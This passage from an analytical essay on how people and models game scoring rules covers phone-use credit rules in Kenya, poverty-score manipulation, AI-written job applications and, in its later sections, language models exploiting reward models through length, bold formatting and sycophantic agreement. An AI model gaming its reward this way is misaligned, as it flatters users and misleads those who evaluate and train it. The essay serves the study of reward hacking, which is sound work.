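For income, the lasso rule paid 0.625 cents per call made and 0.065 cents per text received, and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. The strategy-robust rule paid slightly less for calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents, and replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction for evening texts, which are a little harder to change.

The researchers measured error as the root-mean-square difference between each payment and what the person's actual characteristic should have earned. The table pools all targets.

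| Condition | Lasso error | Strategy-robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual result, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual result, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the lasso rule raised its error by 23 per cent. The disclosed strategy-robust rule had an error 9.3 per cent higher than the hidden lasso rule (about 8 per cent in the 2020 version of the paper). Both comparisons use the hidden lasso rule as the baseline, which suits an institution that now keeps an ordinary rule secret and is considering a switch. The strategy-robust rule's error was about 11 per cent higher when disclosed than when hidden (own calculation).

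When both rules were disclosed, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11 per cent smaller than the other rule's, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. For income alone, the difference was 5 per cent and could easily be due to chance.

The cost model was nearly right about the rule designed to withstand gaming, but it greatly overestimated how much disclosure would hurt the ordinary rule, lasso. It predicted that lasso's error would more than double. Participants probably didn't exploit the easily changed features as thoroughly as the model assumed. The researchers say the model ranks rules well but is less accurate at predicting how badly an easily gamed rule will do.

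When people could see the rule, about 75 per cent of the estimated changes went in the direction it rewarded, compared with only about 39 per cent when they couldn't. People who tried to look rich without seeing the rule seem, if anything, to have sent more texts, which the rule penalised. Few of these changes were statistically significant on their own, but they suggest that hiding the rule in this setting led people to guess badly rather than to stop trying.

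Some features of the study limit what one can infer from the 11 per cent improvement. The researchers chose targets partly because the two kinds of rule differed enough on them, a criterion that was not in their pre-registered plan. They acknowledge that this favours rules more sensitive to manipulation. They also found errors in the costs and the distribution of gaming ability they had used during the experiment. According to their final model, though, the median deployed rule still achieved 90 per cent of the improvement that the best rule would have.

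Phone use was also a weak predictor before any gaming, explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation in income. Ignoring phones and paying everyone the same would therefore have raised the error by at most about 1.3 per cent, whereas disclosing the lasso rule for income raised it by 3.6 per cent (own calculation). The 3.6 per cent estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a little gaming can make a weak proxy worse than no proxy. A lender with better predictors could lose more accuracy to gaming, but would also have more accuracy left afterwards.

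Björkegren and colleagues simulated refitting with the measured costs rather than testing it in the field. After about four rounds, refitting performed almost as well as the strategy-robust rule, and then it got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence, performance eventually fell below its level before any refitting.

### Poverty scores and hidden televisions

Governments that can't observe income often use a household's possessions and living conditions to decide whether it is poor. This gives families a reason to look poorer. Björkegren and colleagues cite two studies of this.

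Camacho and Conover (2011) studied a Colombian programme after local officials learned its eligibility formula. They found manipulation worth about 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people moving or hiding their assets, and of families "borrowing and lending children".

Banerjee and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of including a question about flat-screen televisions in a census in Indonesia. The question caused people to under-report owning these televisions by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey, to seem less wealthy.

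The Indonesian case is falsification, because the televisions were still in the house. Hiding assets and passing off a neighbour's child as one's own are also falsification. Moving a television to a relative's house for the inspector's visit is closer to renting a car for the day, because the household really is without it during the visit. The 7 per cent figure doesn't distinguish between these kinds of behaviour, and it may also include changes officials made to the scores.

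Records like these can show how much people game a known rule, but not which possessions affect a family's income. As with forged grades, hiding a possession doesn't change the outcome, even if the possession itself contributes to it. A learner that treated the records as accurate would conclude that a cow contributes no more to a family's income than a television does, even if the family sells the cow's milk.

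The Kenyan participants, in contrast, actually made the calls and sent the texts. This was gaming in the sense used here, because calling more friends doesn't raise the income or intelligence a person reported at the start.

### When polished writing became cheap

A well-written application used to take time, and employers could treat it as a sign of a good worker. With language models, almost anyone can now write one in seconds.

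Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post short projects and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. An employer there may get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on the proposal.

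Before language models came into wide use, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a sample where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it usually reflected more effort, and applicants who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and the score no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

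These measured changes compare one period with another, and language models may also have changed how productive freelancers were and which jobs employers posted. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before language models, and simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. More able freelancers tended to ask for more money, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge them by. Wages fell by 5 per cent, which made up for the less able workers and left employers better off by less than 1 per cent.

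These percentages describe a simulated market in which proposals carry no information, so they are not estimates of how ChatGPT changed hiring on the website. If employers can still learn something from a proposal, the real effect of the weaker signal should be smaller.

A signal can remain informative after it becomes easier to send. Suppose the effort of tailoring an application grows with the square of the amount of tailoring, with a difficulty coefficient of 1 for a strong applicant and 2 for a weak one, and employers give tailoring a weight of 1. The strong applicant tailors by 1 and the weak one by 0.5. If a new tool halves both coefficients, they tailor by 2 and 1, so the gap between them doubles. If the tool instead gives both applicants a coefficient of 0.5, both tailor by 2 and the employer can't tell them apart (own calculation). The effect depends on whether the tool helps weak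 applicants more than strong ones. The economist Bo Cowgill argues similarly in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that generative AI weakens signals under some conditions and reveals differences in skill more clearly under others.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared Freelancer.com workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Access made cover letters more tailored and raised the chance of a callback, and it seems to have improved the letters of previously weak writers most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but interview invitations didn't rise. The improvements were mainly in standardised parts of the letter that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they put more value on good letters written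 by people.

### Complex prose and weaker papers

Scientists' writing has changed in a similar way. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 in three archives covering most of the sciences. To detect the use of language models, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with those of the original abstracts, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a stand-in for quality.

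Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of machine help, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024.

Unrelated noise in a proxy can shrink its coefficient towards zero but can't make it negative. That can happen only if weaker papers get more of the added polish. In the earlier single-feature example, suppose the amount of gaming has a correlation of −0.5 with the baseline. The coefficient then turns negative only if the amount of gaming varies more than twice as much as the baseline (own calculation). This is possible with language models, because an author can use one to rewrite a whole paper as easily as a sentence.

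Referees may have recognised machine-written prose and marked it down, so part of the reversal may reflect their taste and not the quality of the research. Authors also chose whether to use a language model, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Kusumegi and colleagues say that they don't identify causes. Their method looks only at abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who edited the machine's text heavily. The data end in June 2024, so they cover much weaker models than scientists use now.

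An editor who still treats complex writing as a good sign would be misled about papers written with machine help. Editors could put less weight on style, but Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they may turn to the author's reputation and university instead. That would hurt the researchers who gain most from language models. After they started using these models, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89 per cent more papers, depending on the archive, while authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24 to 46 per cent more.

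### Recovering causes from real responses

None of these studies tests whether a learner can recover true coefficients from how real people respond to its rules. Harris and colleagues recovered them in their admissions experiment, but the applicants were simulated. In October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other work that had estimated, deployed and evaluated rules of their kind under real manipulation. Their own study measures only how well such rules predict.

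The Kenyan experiment had real changes in behaviour and randomly assigned rules, which are most of what the instrument method needs. But the researchers recorded the outcomes at the start, before anyone had a reason to change their behaviour, so the changes couldn't affect the outcomes. At Freelancer.com, access to the AI tool changed how tailored the letters were, and Galdin and Silbert could see whether hired workers finished the job. But employers chose whom to hire partly by reading the letters, which creates the selection problem that Vo and colleagues describe. Cui and colleagues report callbacks, which are employers' decisions and don't show how good the workers are.

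A proper test would assign rules at random, check that people changed their features, and later measure the outcome for everyone, including those the rule turned down. It might also need a very large sample. Suppose each extra phone call actually raised the Kenyan income measure by the 0.625 cents that lasso assigned to it. At the estimated cost, the rule would induce about 1.3 more calls a week, raising the outcome by less than one cent, while the outcome varies between people by about $3.60. The researchers would need about 1.5 million people in each of two groups to get a standard error half the size of the effect. Paying ten times as much per call would reduce that to about 15,000 per group, if calls rose in proportion to the payment (own calculation).

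## Does a language model game its reward model in the same way?

Freelancers and scientists have used language models to make their work look better. A language model can also be in the applicant's position, because developers train it to score well on a rule they fitted to people's judgements.

Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another language model, which answer is better. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a numerical reward, usually a higher one for the preferred answer. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, if two rewards differ by 1, judges should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time. Finally, they adjust the language model to increase the reward minus a penalty that grows as its answers drift from its original ones. The whole procedure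 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model is the posted rule, the language model is the agent and the quality of an answer is the outcome. Length, bold type and agreement with the user are possible proxies.

### Features that already vary widely are cheap to move

Describe each answer by its features x, measured from the average of the starting model's answers. Suppose these features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum w·x. The penalty is a coefficient η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The distribution with the highest average reward after the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(w·x/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It is therefore proportional to

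exp(−½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + w·x/η).

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean of Σw/η, so training shifts the average features by Σw/η. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use this closed form in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

The divergence between two Gaussians that share the covariance Σ and have means Δ apart is ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, so training maximises w·Δ − ½Δᵀ(ηΣ⁻¹)Δ. An applicant with quadratic costs solves the same problem, with the cost matrix C = ηΣ⁻¹, and the best response is C⁻¹w = Σw/η. If the features vary independently, each feature's cost number is η divided by its variance. Suppose η is 1 and, among the starting answers, accuracy has a variance of 0.1 and length has a variance of 1. The cost numbers are then 10 and 1, as for grades and cars, and a reward of (0.5, 0.5) raises accuracy by 0.05 and length by 0.5 (own calculation).

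The correspondence is idealised. Real reward models are not weighted sums of a few features, and Lamparth and colleagues say they don't intend the Gaussian case as an empirical model of RLHF.

This case also differs from the university example, where the correlation between grades and cars had nothing to do with how hard either was to change. Here, Σ determines both the correlation between features and how hard they are to change. If long answers were always the accurate ones, training could only raise length and accuracy together. The reward model's mistake would then do no harm, but we couldn't detect it from the new answers (own calculation).

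### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD pairs answers that a model wrote under good and bad instructions. They grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (tokens are words or parts of words), then compared the rewards in each band before and after training.

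| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length after training with a penalty three times as heavy | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

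The models in the last row were trained without the reward model and were rewarded only for giving answers close to a target length. They won about as often as the models trained on people's preferences. However, the judges were language models imitating people, and they may favour long answers. Length also can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time, although these answers were longer than those from the length-only training.

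Removing the influence of length on the reward model was difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's agreement with the judges fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent. On RLCD, balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Formatting has similar effects. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several patterns, such as bold type or a list. For each pattern, they made 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that one contained the pattern. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5 per cent of cases and the version with a list in 75.75 per cent. One widely used type of reward model favoured bold type in 95.5 per cent of pairs.

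Very little data can produce such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing a list from a set of 71,600 preference pairs, and the resulting reward model favoured lists in 51 per cent of test pairs. When they added about 500 pairs in which the answer with a list always won, or 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 per cent. They also trained a language model with each of four reward models. Its use of bold type and lists increased every time, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither.

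Changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content. In the Gaussian idealisation, "easier" means that the starting model's answers already vary more in format than in quality.

### Agreeing with the user

Some proxies are binary, such as whether an answer agrees with a false belief the user has expressed. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that the correspondence holds for these proxies without the Gaussian assumption. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. When the penalty weight η is large, training changes this share by about p(1 − p)/η times the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers.

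The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no feature, so a feature with higher variance is again easier to change. A model that rarely agrees to begin with is therefore hard to push towards flattery. With η = 1 and a reward difference of 0.2, a model that agrees half the time would agree about 5 percentage points more often after training, while one that agrees 2 per cent of the time would agree only 0.4 points more often (own calculation).

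Under a lighter penalty, the average difference in reward isn't enough to predict the direction of the change, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward differences were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### Correcting one proxy can strengthen another

A developer who knows that a reward model gives long answers higher scores can subtract a length penalty from the score. But removing the weight on one feature also changes how training shifts every feature correlated with it. Suppose length and expressed confidence each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. With η = 1 and weights of 0.5 on length and 0.2 on confidence, training lowers confidence by 0.05. If the developer removes the weight on length,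 training raises confidence by 0.2 (own calculation).

Lamparth and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in a real model. They trained Meta's small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a standard reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, repeating each setting four times. As the deduction rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell from 56 to 41 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Training without the deduction left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the deduction caused these changes. Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, though, and some of that fall may come directly from shortening the answers.

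Other researchers try to build reward models that ignore proxies from the start:

- *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) justifies its method under the assumption that true quality depends on only a few causal attributes.
- *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) planted agreeing phrases in its training data and varied how well they predicted correctness. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a random one.
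- *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) contaminated part of a preference dataset with flattery and also found the ordinary Bradley–Terry model vulnerable.
- *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal information about an answer. Its rewards for mathematical answers hardly changed with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bands.

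In the planted tests, the researchers know the proxy because they planted it. A developer usually doesn't know it, and so faces the same difficulty as a university that wants to use only causal features. A fixed set of answers has the same limitation as the university's old records, so flat rewards on it don't show that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or reduces quality, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof changes only the starting language model and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same.

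To find out, the developer has to train a language model on the corrected reward and measure several features of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence of this kind.

### Refitting when the judges like the proxy

The developer can also refit the reward model to answers from the trained language model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a reward model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in place of human judges. The reward models fitted to its labels had 70 or 160 million parameters.

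In the first round, strong training drove the true score, as the large model measured it, below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive under equally strong training, and the gap between the fitted and true rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, as it did in Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, but here even refitting on the latest round alone helped. Restarting each round from the original language model was safer than continuing from the previous round, because a model that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover when training continued with the next.

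In this experiment the large model's score defines quality, so the labels are correct by definition. Human judges, however, may favour the proxy themselves. Suppose only accuracy matters, but judges rate an answer at its accuracy plus 0.3 times its length. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the weights (1, 0.3) for accuracy and length. Given the earlier variances and η = 1, training raises accuracy by 0.1 and length by 0.3. The judges' rating rises by 0.19, of which 0.09 comes from length. When the developer shows the new answers to the same judges and refits the reward model, it learns the same weights, however many rounds follow (own calculation).

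The rule is stable and predicts its labels perfectly, but the learner has learned what the judges like, not what makes an answer good. With the rented car, the learner could discover that the feature was useless because the student's results came later and didn't depend on the car. But a judge sees how long an answer is while deciding how good it is, so the label changes with the length.

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to bias in the preference data, which they argue optimisation can amplify but not create. Hiring more judges won't necessarily remove this bias. Averaging their scores reduces independent errors, but if every judge adds 0.3 for length, the average still includes that 0.3. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that judges who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which checking whether they agree doesn't reveal.

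Asking raters more specific questions may reduce the bias. Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting biases in a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following than in datasets based on one overall preference. Checking the facts in answers would help more directly. If the developer in the example replaced half of the ratings with verified accuracy and fitted all the labels together, the weight on length would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. Fitting the two kinds of label separately would show the full bias of 0.3 (own calculation).

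### When optimising a proxy is harmless

A reward that includes a proxy can still lead to better answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They model optimisation as keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and ask what happens to G as m rises. This resembles sampling many answers and keeping those with the highest reward. They distinguish four outcomes:

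| Outcome | Correlation between M and G among the cases kept | Average of G among the cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The result depends on how often extreme values occur and on how G and ξ are related. If both are Gaussian and G has the larger variance, the effect is benign because the average of the goal G grows in proportion to m. The rate is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ and c is their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the average rises by two thirds of a unit for each unit of m. The measure becomes useless for ranking the remaining cases, but those cases are very good.

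The goal rises whenever a + c is positive, so the condition on the variances is stricter than necessary. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by 0.25 for each unit of m, so optimisation can do unlimited harm even in the Gaussian case. The sum a + c is the covariance between quality and reward, and penalised training changes average quality by (a + c)/η. Both kinds of optimisation therefore improve answers only if better answers already tend to earn higher rewards in the starting model (own calculation).

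The weak outcome comes from earlier work that assumed that G and ξ are independent. It occurs when ξ has a *heavy tail* and G doesn't. A heavy tail means that extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian. A very high score then almost always reflects a large discrepancy, so selecting for high scores does little to select for quality.

For the strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which ξ has a heavy tail and its largest values tend to occur when G is small. The average of G among the cases kept falls roughly as (s/m)ᵇ⁻¹, where s sets the scale of ξ and b here describes its tail. With s = 1 and a threshold of m = 10, the average is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4 (own calculation). A higher b means a lighter tail, so in this example a lighter tail leads to a lower average of G. They constructed this one case and don't claim that every heavy-tailed discrepancy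 related to the goal behaves this way.

Heavy tails also weaken the penalty meant to keep a language model near its starting behaviour. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when rewards have a heavy tail, there is always a way of answering that gets an arbitrarily high reward and a small penalty despite low true quality.

### Where the comparison fails

Singhal and colleagues' results can be used to test the Gaussian formula. It predicts that tripling the penalty η should cut the increase in length by two thirds, giving averages of 143 tokens on WebGPT, 221 on Stack and 71 on RLCD. The measured averages were 120, 250 and 97, and on RLCD the heavier penalty didn't shorten the answers at all. The formula also implies that length's share of the reward gain equals the square of its correlation with reward. From the reported correlations, the shares would be 52, 30 and 45 per cent, but the measured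 shares were 98, 47 and 73 (own calculation). The formula ranks the datasets correctly by this share but underestimates how heavily training relied on length.

The formula also cannot reproduce what Wolf and colleagues saw in their first round, when the true score rose and then fell, because in the Gaussian case reducing the penalty moves quality steadily in one direction.

These failures occur partly because training samples answers from the language model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, without anyone choosing a response at a known cost. An applicant, by contrast, can read the rule, compare prices and rent a car she has never driven before. Training can stop well before it reaches the best response, and it can't reinforce a kind of answer that never appears in the samples, however high its reward would be.

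The developer also sets η, so the learner controls part of the agent's cost, which no university can do. But η multiplies the cost of every feature equally. In the Gaussian case, doubling η halves the gains in both length and accuracy, so their ratio stays the same (own calculation). To raise the cost of length relative to accuracy, the developer would have to start from a model whose answers vary less in length.
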